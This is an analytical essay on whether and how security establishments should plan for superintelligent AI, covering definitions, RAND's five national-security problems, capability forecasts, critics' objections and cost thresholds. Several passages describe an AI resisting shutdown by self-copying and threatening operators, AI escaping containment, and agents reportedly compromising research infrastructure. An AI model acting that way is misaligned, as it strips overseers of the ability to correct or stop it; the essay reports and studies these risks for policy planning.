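# Should Security Establishments Plan for Superintelligent AI, and How?

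## Security establishments, superintelligence and what it means to plan for a possibility

A state's security establishment is the group of institutions that guard it against attack and upheaval: its intelligence agencies, armed forces and defence ministry, and the councils and think tanks that advise them. These institutions spend much of their effort planning for events that may never happen. In recent years, some AI researchers and policy analysts have asked them to plan also for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

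Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at the American research organisation RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI with human-level or superhuman abilities is plausible, and that the consequences would be so profound that the national security community should take it seriously and plan for it (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Few officials would object, but they might disagree a good deal about what planning should involve, because it can mean anything from a paragraph in a report to a budget that runs for years.

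### Who does what

The United States publishes enough about its procedures to show how the work divides.

American law requires the country's intelligence agencies, together called the Intelligence Community, to report every year on threats to the country. The *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) listed organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition among major powers and weapons of mass destruction as the top concerns for the homeland. It deals mainly with the coming year. A Polish commentary, the Sobieski Institute's *Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), points out that the American document ranks threats but does not set a course of action.

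Defence ministries and armed forces turn warnings into plans and purchases. Military staffs write contingency plans when there is no crisis. *Joint Planning*, The Lightning Press' commercial guide to American doctrine, describes these as plans for designated threats and catastrophic events. One purpose of such planning is to give the president and the defence secretary options when a crisis comes, according to NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

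The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes how the US Department of Defense moves from guidance on priorities to five-year funding plans for its military departments and agencies, and then to a budget request for the first of the five years. A cycle typically begins more than two years before the department spends the money. If an idea first entered the guidance in December 2026, the department would ordinarily begin spending on it in about 2029.

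Think tanks supply ideas, and they can risk being early or wrong in a way that an agency cannot. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* aims to help decision-makers anticipate and prepare for human-level AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the US president, proposes several national programmes on the model of the Manhattan Project, a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, and a set of options for destroying, disrupting or delaying hostile AI systems. Councils provide a step between ideas and decisions. The best known is the US National Security Council, where the heads of departments and agencies argue over options before the president chooses.

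Advanced AI fits this machinery awkwardly in one respect, because private companies are building the most capable systems, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves. In recorded remarks that accompany the testimony, Mitre called this a difficulty and urged the government to make sure its own security staff understand the current state of the technology. Agencies that have long watched foreign arsenals have less practice at following commercial laboratories in their own country.

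### Three terms, and why they call for different plans

By 2026 AI systems had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and had found, checked and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list these results in *From AGI to ASI* and judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level.

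Writers use several terms for what may come next, and often swap them.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy, science or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and defined it by effects so that it would include systems that lack many human abilities. Readers tended to take the term too lightly because it reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, so Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the original industrial revolution than after the Black Death or either world war. Others use "transformative" more loosely. *The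 Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for example, distinguishes levels of transformation, the lowest of which is change in a single sector such as warfare.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about which humans it must match. Genewein and colleagues use the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult, and adapts psychological tests designed for people to measure how far AI is from that level. The paper also mentions a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A government plan written to take effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore have at least three possible start dates, depending on the definition.

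The definition of *superintelligence* given at the start follows the wording of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Genewein and colleagues describe it more concretely as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They write that such a system would still not be omniscient or omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit what any machine can do.

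An example for each term shows why one plan will not do for all of them.

One way to picture AGI is as a large supply of cheap expert labour. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could, on command, do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1% of the profession. Such a model need be no more capable than a very good programmer, because its advantage comes from the number of copies and how easily that number grows. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy a trained system together with its memory, and start or halt copies as required. A ministry planning for this has to think about quantities. It would want to know who owns the chips and electricity needed to run the copies, how fast its own staff could put them to work, and how a few hundred human defenders would protect a network against attackers who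 never run short of labour.

Transformative AI could give a rival a sudden scientific lead. Karnofsky allowed for systems that speed up particular, highly important areas of science and remain limited elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a military example, a "transparent ocean" in which AI reveals the position of submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Those submarines deter attack because an enemy cannot find them, so a state that could find them all might hope to strike without retaliation. The AI that made this possible might be mediocre at everything else. Planning for such a breakthrough is much like earlier work against technological surprise. It requires intelligence on foreign laboratories and a deterrent that does not depend on one kind of concealment.

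Superintelligence raises the possibility of a system that nobody directs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, described such a case in the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. A superintelligent system whose goals included its own preservation would have reason to copy itself onto poorly protected computers around the world, and to persuade or threaten the people who might switch it off. This would be an extreme form of loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Security establishments are mostly used to opponents with a capital city, an ambassador and something to lose. A plan for loss of control would have to settle who may order a data centre to shut down, and how governments would communicate if they no longer trusted their networks.

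The examples match the terms only loosely. Mitre treats loss of control as a problem that AGI could already pose. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that runs complex cyber campaigns against power grids and AI that sustains itself indefinitely and defends its own existence. Planners would do better to tie their plans to events like these than to wait for agreement that one of the three labels applies.

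### What a planning possibility is

A planning possibility is an event that an institution prepares for without predicting that it will happen. Bengio reasoned this way about AGI, writing that research obstacles might delay it by many years or even decades, but that precaution requires attention to whatever is both plausible and potentially catastrophic. Participants in a workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, similarly concluded in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

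Four other things are easy to confuse with a planning possibility.

A forecast states what will probably happen, or how probable an event is. The Intelligence Community made one in its 2026 assessment when it projected that the missile threat to the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. Anyone can check that projection in 2035. A plan prepares for what might happen, so a year without fires does not show that a town was wrong to keep a fire brigade. Events still need to be somewhat plausible to be worth planning for, or the list would be endless. Karnofsky thought that nobody could confidently forecast the date of transformative AI, but he prioritized the subject partly because he judged that its chance of arriving within twenty years was not trivial.

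The AI section of the 2026 threat assessment mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. This does not mean that the agencies examined the idea and dismissed it, because a threat assessment ranks dangers over a stated period. An event that might be several years away can fall outside an assessment of the next year and still belong in a ten-year plan.

A worst-case assumption takes the gravest version of an event as given and sizes every measure to fit. Someone who planned for AI this way would prepare only for human extinction, and would have little to offer if a hostile state instead used AI to do the work of a million programmers cheaply. A top priority outranks other claims on money and attention, but most possibilities that governments plan for never do. A government can prepare for superintelligence without deciding that it matters more than terrorism.

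Older dangers show whether these distinctions hold up.

Epidemiologists expect another severe pandemic eventually but cannot name the year or the pathogen. Before 2020, Britain and other countries had written plans for an influenza pandemic, but got a coronavirus pandemic instead. They had planned for the right kind of event though not the right virus, which is about as much as planners can hope for when they cannot predict what will happen. Planning strictly for the worst case would have served them less well, since a disease that kills half the population calls for different measures from one that fills the hospitals.

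Asteroid strikes show the difference between planning and forecasting more clearly. Astronomers know of no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the coming century, so the best available forecast is that none will. Governments still pay for telescopes to search for them, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. This work costs little by the standards of defence, and nobody has had to make asteroids a top priority to do it.

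A surprise nuclear attack is an awkward case because it is both a possibility to plan for and a top priority. The United States, Britain and France keep missile submarines at sea at all times, partly to prevent an attack that few people predict for any given year. If deterrence works, the attack never happens, so its absence is very weak evidence about whether the money was well spent.

Unlike superintelligence, all of these dangers have already appeared in some form. Pandemics have killed millions, asteroids have left craters, and nuclear weapons exist. A closer parallel, discussed in the Intelligence Community's assessment, is a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption that now protects banking, medical and government records. No country has built one, and the agencies call the timetable unclear, but they report that the prospect has strengthened interest in encryption that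 such a machine could not break. So security institutions sometimes prepare for a machine that does not exist. The parallel is limited because engineers can say in advance which codes a quantum computer would threaten, while nobody can give a comparably exact list of what superintelligence would threaten.

### Five steps of preparation

Institutions prepare to different degrees, and an outsider can often tell the degree from what they produce.

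| Step | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Mention | A sentence in a threat report or strategy |
| Monitoring | An analyst with the assigned task of following the subject |
| Exercise | A simulated crisis in which officials practise their decisions |
| Written contingency plan | A document with named owners for each action |
| Funded preparation | A line in a budget |

The scale organises the sections that follow and has no official standing. Institutions need not go through its levels in order, and the highest level is not always the right goal, since one competent analyst may be enough for a remote danger.

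The Intelligence Community mentioned control of AI in its 2026 threat assessment, writing in the middle of a passage on the technology's promise that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". The AI section does not define what a failure of control would look like or assign anyone to watch for it. Monitoring would begin with giving an analyst that job. The analyst would need a list of warning indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that an event has become more likely or nearer.

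RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that makes recommendations to the president. A think tank's exercises are evidence of government preparation only to the extent that serving officials take part and bring the lessons back to their offices.

The U.S. Army War College's *Contingency Plans* describes plans at several levels of detail. The least detailed, a commander's estimate, sets out possible courses of action and may be only a briefing or a memorandum. A base plan adds the main forces, the support they need and a timeline. Either would count as a written plan on the scale above if it made someone responsible for each action, but a commander's estimate might take a small staff a few weeks, while a base plan requires work from people across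 a command.

Budgets also need a closer look, because not all AI spending pays for preparation. The programmes that the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed would mostly help the United States acquire AGI. They would do less for a government that discovered that another country had AGI, or that a system had escaped its operators' control. Mitre asked for plans for both of those contingencies.

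This is why "taking it seriously" means little until somebody names a specific step. Suppose a minister tells a parliamentary committee that the government takes superintelligence seriously. One member pictures a funded team with authority over data centres, while the minister means two sentences in last year's strategy. Both are satisfied, and nothing in the ministry changes. If the committee had asked who the responsible analyst was, or when the last exercise took place, the misunderstanding would have quickly become clear. Naming a step also helps sceptics. An official who believes superintelligence is decades away, if it comes at all, can reasonably refuse a budget line and still agree to assign an analyst, at the cost of one salary.

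## The argument for planning, and the objections to each premise

Mitre gave the Senate two reasons to plan for AGI: it is plausible, and its consequences would be profound. Those reasons do not quite settle the matter. A burst of radiation from a nearby exploding star would also have profound consequences, and physics allows it, but defence ministries do not plan for one because they could do almost nothing about it. A complete argument must add that preparation would help and that governments can afford it. It has four premises:

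1. Superintelligence is plausible within the period that security plans cover.
2. It would bear on the core missions of security institutions.
3. Preparing early achieves something that reacting late cannot.
4. The cost is small beside the stakes, and beside other things that governments already plan for.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should conclude that security establishments ought to plan for superintelligence. The conclusion does not specify which steps they should take to prepare.

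As with any contingency, the argument for planning does not depend on a prediction that it will happen. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, explain that RAND accepts AI at or above the human level as a "technically credible possibility" while treating its timing as uncertain. They think anyone who assumed the opposite would risk being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued similarly in The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that nobody knows whether AGI is possible and that policymakers should take precautions anyway.

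### Plausibility within the planning period

The length of the period depends on the plan. A missile submarine ordered in 2026 may still be at sea in the 2060s. Someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years could therefore leave it out of the annual threat assessment but still want the submarine's designers to consider it.

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns how much AI research AI systems can do. If they took over most of that work, each generation could speed up the design of the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason to think superintelligence might follow soon after AGI.

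The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run software largely on their own, finish research tasks without human help. In October they finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, higher than the March rate for the shorter tasks. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

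OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they had learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. Other figures from the same report suggest that the researchers find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, although some of the rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. Given a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that between January and July, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

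Progress in mathematics has been faster still. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. When its top tier (Tier 4) appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article in the technology outlet QbitAI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version that September and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong models from one another.

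Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer. It can do so for most problems in mathematics and coding, which helps to explain the speed of progress there. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, has also studied tasks that a computer cannot check. Its original chart showed that the length of task leading models could complete, measured by how long people take, was doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated that work with much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

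This weakness should reassure security planners more about some problems than others. An intruder can usually tell quickly whether a break-in has worked, so attacks on computer networks are more like coding than philosophy. There is no similarly quick way to check whether a foreign leader is bluffing.

The closest outside look at AI's effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty runs from about 1.3 times, which would make AI a helpful tool, to 3 times, which would mean it is already changing the pace of the field. Mowshowitz,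 a commentator who expects rapid progress, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Both forecasts are about AGI, so anyone who uses them as evidence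 for superintelligence has to add an estimate of how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. In the defence press, Croxton reported that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027 (*'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026).

The best-known dissent from this picture is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that an invention changes the world only as people adopt it, and that people adopt slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in practice. They also predicted that AI would not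 meaningfully beat teams of trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. If they are right, intelligence agencies are fairly safe from superhuman competition in one of their central skills.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest adopters. Hospitals still had no good AI for sepsis, but one study had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The group cares mainly about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and pointed out that the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers. It also saw no reason why forecasting skill should be limited to the level of the best people alive today, since better methods have raised that level several times since the 1980s. Its central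 claim was that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make most arguments about what AI cannot do obsolete.

By November 2026 the two sides had moved closer on capability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously enough to measure it. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but patients will wait for clinical trials unless someone redesigns the trials. The paper also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a machine can check and on open-ended ones. As evidence, it reports the authors' own test, in which leading agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected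 the resulting papers.

The bottleneck argument is persuasive for hospitals and much of the economy, and it fits armed forces rather well because they buy and retrain slowly. It applies less to a cyberattack, which needs no regulator's approval or cooperation from the victim, or to research inside an AI company, where the developers of the tools are also their keenest users. Planners who accept Kapoor and colleagues' view should therefore expect AI to affect computer networks well before it affects fleets and armies. That view would not justify leaving superintelligence out of a ten-year plan, because a few places could have very capable systems even if most adopt AI slowly.

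### What superintelligence would do to the missions of security institutions

Mitre and Predd described five hard national security problems in a February 2025 RAND paper, and Mitre's testimony summarizes them. The paper is about AGI, but each problem would be at least as hard with superintelligence.

The sudden appearance of a decisive weapon is the most dramatic. Mitre imagines an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's networks that its owner could strike once and leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting a phrase from Cold War nuclear strategy.

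Mitre's question to the senators about a million expert programmers illustrates this problem, because a model with that capability could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. Suppose its developer tells the government on a Friday that it will release the model on Monday. One official would have to decide whether to ask for a delay, and whether power grid operators should get the model first so that they can repair their software before attackers look for flaws in it. Another would have to decide what to tell allies. It is not obvious which official would be responsible for responding to the company.

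AGI might also change the balance of power without any single weapon. Mitre lists some of the contests it could tip, such as hiding against finding, precision against mass, and central against local command. In the contest between precision and mass, for example, a country that relies on a few hundred excellent aircraft might lose its advantage to one whose AI can direct a hundred thousand cheap drones. Based on the history of military innovation, Mitre thinks that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Kapoor and colleagues take a similar view of this problem. If they are right, a slow-moving ministry has a reason to begin early.

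A third worry is that AGI could help people with bad intentions and little training build dangerous weapons. It could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and answers questions when something goes wrong. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one. But other technologies are also making the practical work easier, and AI agents could do some of it themselves. Counterterrorism services decide whom to watch partly by who has the skills to do harm, so they could have many more people to watch.

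The next problem Mitre identifies is an AI that breaks out of the computers meant to contain it and becomes an actor in its own right. The loss of control that Bengio described is the extreme case. Smaller failures of containment have already happened. In July 2026, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. No agency has traditionally been responsible for this problem, whereas the others extend work that some agency already does.

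Finally, the pursuit of AGI could make the world less stable before AGI exists. A government that believed its rival was a few weeks from a decisive lead might attack the rival's data centres, or threaten to, even if the rival was years away or on the wrong path. Mitre says perceptions of what AGI can do could become as critical as the technology itself.

In a talk in June 2025, Mitre warned that progress on one problem could also make another worse. For instance, a government that hurried to get a decisive cyber weapon first would give its rivals more reason to panic. Sharing powerful models widely among allies, so that they could all adapt, would give thieves more places to steal the models from.

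Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and international security at Georgia Tech, thinks this whole way of talking is mistaken, and in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) he compares it to religious prophecy about the end of the world. In the familiar story, a godlike machine arrives in 2027 and brings abundance or extinction, and only those who understood in time are ready. Lindsay finds the same habit among respected strategists. He says Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde, describes AI as both a source of order and a force that destabilises everything, and as a creator of both ignorance and certainty. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay thinks a story built on contradictions can support any conclusion its teller likes.

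Lindsay also asks who benefits from fear of AGI. AI companies can use it to argue for regulations that would burden smaller competitors, and defence contractors can use it to sell expensive weapons. Academics call part of this securitisation, which means treating an issue as a threat to the state and so justifying exceptional measures. Lindsay cites cyber policy as a precedent, because talk of catastrophic cyberwar drew attention away from espionage, which is less dramatic but much more common.

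These criticisms are a good reason to discount the forecasts of people who run AI companies, and to treat OpenAI's measurements of itself with some of the same caution. They apply less to results that outsiders can check, such as a solved mathematics problem. Lindsay was also writing in November 2025, before most of the evidence described above. The objection about contradiction is sound when one author asserts both claims at once. But planners routinely prepare for futures that could not all happen, and someone who writes one scenario in which AI creates order and another in which it creates chaos is not claiming that either will happen.

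Lindsay's deeper objection is that computers do not care about anything. War depends on judgement about goals and values, and Lindsay thinks this part of a commander's work is as human now as it was in the Bronze Age. That may be true, but most of RAND's list would still apply. A million artificial programmers would not need values of their own if a human general supplied the target. The objection applies most directly to the artificial actor, but even there a system might do great harm by competently pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it. Planners can still learn from Lindsay to insist that anyone making a claim about AGI specify which mission AGI threatens and by what steps.

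### What early preparation can achieve

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, defend early planning with three recent American cases. George W. Bush's administration meant to reduce the country's commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed its course. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world pulled the United States back in. Joe Biden's administration wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow so that it could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. They argue that in each case policymakers could foresee many of the underlying trends but failed to plan for the hardest events those trends might produce, and so had to rebuild their strategies in a hurry.

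Chorev and Predd chose their cases with hindsight, and they do not count the trends that leaders foresaw and ignored without harm. The cases show that surprise is harmful, but showing that a plan would have helped also requires examples of plans that did. Ukraine is a partial example, because American and allied officials had prepared sanctions over the preceding winter and could impose the first of them within days of the invasion. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about how far AI will go. Despite their title, they do not ask anyone to treat the worst case as certain.

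The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for early work with a story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Henshall retells the story in *Stuart Russell*, a profile for *Time* magazine. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic reply saying it is out of the office and will respond when it returns. The reply is absurd because such a warning would clearly call for immediate work, even though the date is vague and little is known about the aliens. But the story takes the arrival as given, which a sceptic about AGI would not, so it supports early preparation only for someone who already finds AGI's arrival plausible. Russell told Henshall that humanity "returned to the office" in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

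Russell gives the reasoning more directly in a passage, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. If the danger arrives in year *T* and preparation takes *L* years, work must begin by *T* − *L*. Under the Pentagon's budget cycle, money for a project proposed in December 2026 would arrive in about 2029. If Hassabis is right, AGI will arrive between late 2028 and late 2029.

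An uncertain arrival date makes waiting more dangerous than it looks. Suppose a planner thinks that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the twenty years from 2029 to 2048, and that preparation takes three years. If the planner begins in January 2035, preparation will be finished by January 2038, before the midpoint of the range at the end of that year. The planner would still have a 45% chance of being too late, because nine of the twenty years would already have passed.

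All of this assumes that there is something useful to prepare. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this in his review of Russell's book, because nobody then knew even the rough outlines of such distant systems. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes. They argued that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. The AI Futures Project replied by citing problems that earlier generations left to grow, including climate change, public debt and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. These are weak analogies, since people understood the basic mechanism of each problem long before they acted on it.

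Britain's preparations for air raids are a better test, because officials made them for a kind of war that nobody had yet fought. By late 1938 the government had handed out some 38 million gas masks, which proved useless because German aircraft never dropped gas on British cities. But the government had also recruited air-raid wardens, planned to move children out of the cities and organised extra firefighters, and all of these were in heavy use by the end of 1940. Settling who would do what proved more useful than preparing for a particular weapon, because those arrangements still worked when the enemy used a different one.

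The same division applies to superintelligence. A technical method for shutting down one AI design may well be obsolete before anyone needs it. But a decision about who may order a shutdown would still be useful if the design changed, as would a list of people with security clearances who understand how AI companies work. Access to evidence may take the longest to arrange. An agreement with Anthropic let METR study the company closely, but the public report left out most of the best evidence. A government that waits for a crisis before asking for access could have only the public report to rely on.

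Hanson's objection has also weakened with time. In 2019 nobody could run experiments on anything resembling AGI. By 2026 researchers could observe how agents work and fail, so planners can base at least some of their preparations on evidence. Anything specific to a system vastly more capable than these agents is still guesswork, and a sensible plan would contain little of it.

### What planning costs, and what it takes from present threats

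Planning costs little money. Twenty analysts at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year, less than 0.001 per cent of the American defence budget. If each used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, that would add about $12 million a year at list prices.

Attention is scarcer, because a defence minister has few hours for anything that is not urgent, and few officials understand both AI and military planning. The subjects that could lose out include those Lindsay raised in late 2025, when he was more worried about the politics of 2027 than about AGI. He pointed to a polarised American election season, China's preparations for an attack on Taiwan and a nuclear crisis over Ukraine. He also listed what he calls the "normal" problems of military AI, such as leaders who start wars because they expect AI to win them, and officers who rely on AI until they can no longer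 think a problem through. These dangers come from systems that already exist, and the experts best placed to work on them are the people a superintelligence team would try to hire.

A columnist for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, ranked the dangers the other way in 2026, judging Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, a more consequential warning than the war around Iran. Wars are deadly, but analysts know a good deal about how they escalate, and leaders have a playbook for limiting them that they lack for AI. This is a fair argument for moving a few people to work on AI, since the first analyst of a neglected danger will probably add more than the thousandth analyst of a familiar one. It doesn't extend to moving hundreds, because the playbook for wars works only if enough people know how to use it.

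How much the two kinds of work compete depends on what planners choose to do. Repairing vulnerable networks protects a country from today's criminals as well as from a superhuman attacker. Teaching officers how AI systems fail helps with Lindsay's normal problems as much as with loss of control. But a study of how to bargain with a superintelligent machine would be almost useless if no such machine were ever built. A ministry short of experts can begin with the work that serves both purposes and add the rest if the evidence becomes stronger.

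Judging the cost of planning only against the stakes is risky. If the possible loss is human extinction, even a minute probability can seem to justify any expense, so officials need a probability threshold for the calculation to be meaningful. Comparing the cost with spending on other possible disasters is a more reliable guide. Governments fund the search for asteroids without expecting an impact, and a small team to plan for superintelligence is an ordinary expense by comparison.

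The premise would not cover a national crash programme to build AGI first, sometimes called a new Manhattan Project. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, which gives an idea of the sums involved. Such a programme could also provoke rivals, and its supporters cannot justify it by citing the low cost of employing twenty analysts.

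### How much of each premise the conclusion needs

People disagree most about whether superintelligence is plausible. Forecasts for AGI range from a 65% chance before 2028 to Lindsay's judgement that the chance by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 is "approximately zero". The next sharpest disagreement is over what officials should neglect in order to study it, which may divide even people who agree about the technology. Critics of early preparation mostly doubt particular plans. Few people who find superintelligence plausible deny that it would concern armed forces and intelligence agencies.

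Much of this disagreement is about claims stronger than the argument requires.

| Premise | The strong claim that people dispute | The weaker claim that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Superintelligence will probably arrive within a few years | Nobody can responsibly rule it out for the life of the plans that governments are now writing |
| Core missions | It would give one state permanent dominance, or end human control | It would cause at least one of RAND's five problems |
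| Early preparation | Planners can foresee how the technology will work | At least one useful measure takes longer to arrange than the likely warning time |
| Cost | It deserves priority over war and terrorism | The first steps cost little and partly serve other purposes |

The weaker claims support only modest planning, such as a responsible analyst, an exercise and a short written plan. To justify spending billions, or moving its best people off work on Taiwan, a government needs claims much closer to the strong ones. Kapoor and colleagues could accept every entry in the right-hand column, and they call for "dramatic institutional change" to adapt to advanced AI.

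Lindsay would also reject the weaker claim about plausibility, because he thinks people who expect AGI misunderstand intelligence, organisations and war. He admits that a short essay cannot cover those questions adequately. A planner would need a fuller argument before treating the chance as zero through 2041, particularly after the results of 2026. Even a planner convinced by Lindsay would have a reason to keep one analyst on the subject, since a rival government might believe in AGI and act on that belief.

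## How much evidence should be required before planning begins

Keeping one analyst on superintelligence requires very little evidence, but spending billions on it should require a great deal. Officials who argue about whether "the evidence is there" often confuse who has to make the case with how strong it has to be, both of which are part of the burden of evidence.

In an American criminal case, the state must always justify its actions, but how much evidence it needs depends on what it wants to do. A police officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone in the street and probable cause to search a house. Only a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The police aren't expected to have enough evidence to convict before they ask questions, because asking questions is how they gather it.

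The burden of proof in security planning could depend on how drastic the proposed step is. An agency that assigns an analyst to follow AI laboratories can reassign that person next year and lose only a salary, so sceptics should have to explain why the agency shouldn't do it. An exercise or a short written plan takes up busy people's time, so its supporters should at least be able to describe a plausible sequence of events. When a government wants to buy hardware, take emergency powers or threaten another state, supporters should have to show that the danger is likely enough to justify the measure and that the measure would help.

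The evidence required should depend on how easily a measure can be reversed, as well as on its cost. An order that lets the army seize private data centres costs almost nothing to write but is hard to undo, so it deserves closer scrutiny than a $50 million research programme that a legislature can cancel.

### A threshold for spending

A simple calculation gives the probability of disaster that would justify the costly steps. Let *p* be the annual probability that superintelligence causes a disaster, and *L* the loss to an unprepared country. Preparation costs *C* a year and prevents a fraction *r* of that loss.

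Without preparation, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the country pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Preparing is cheaper on average when

*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*rL*).

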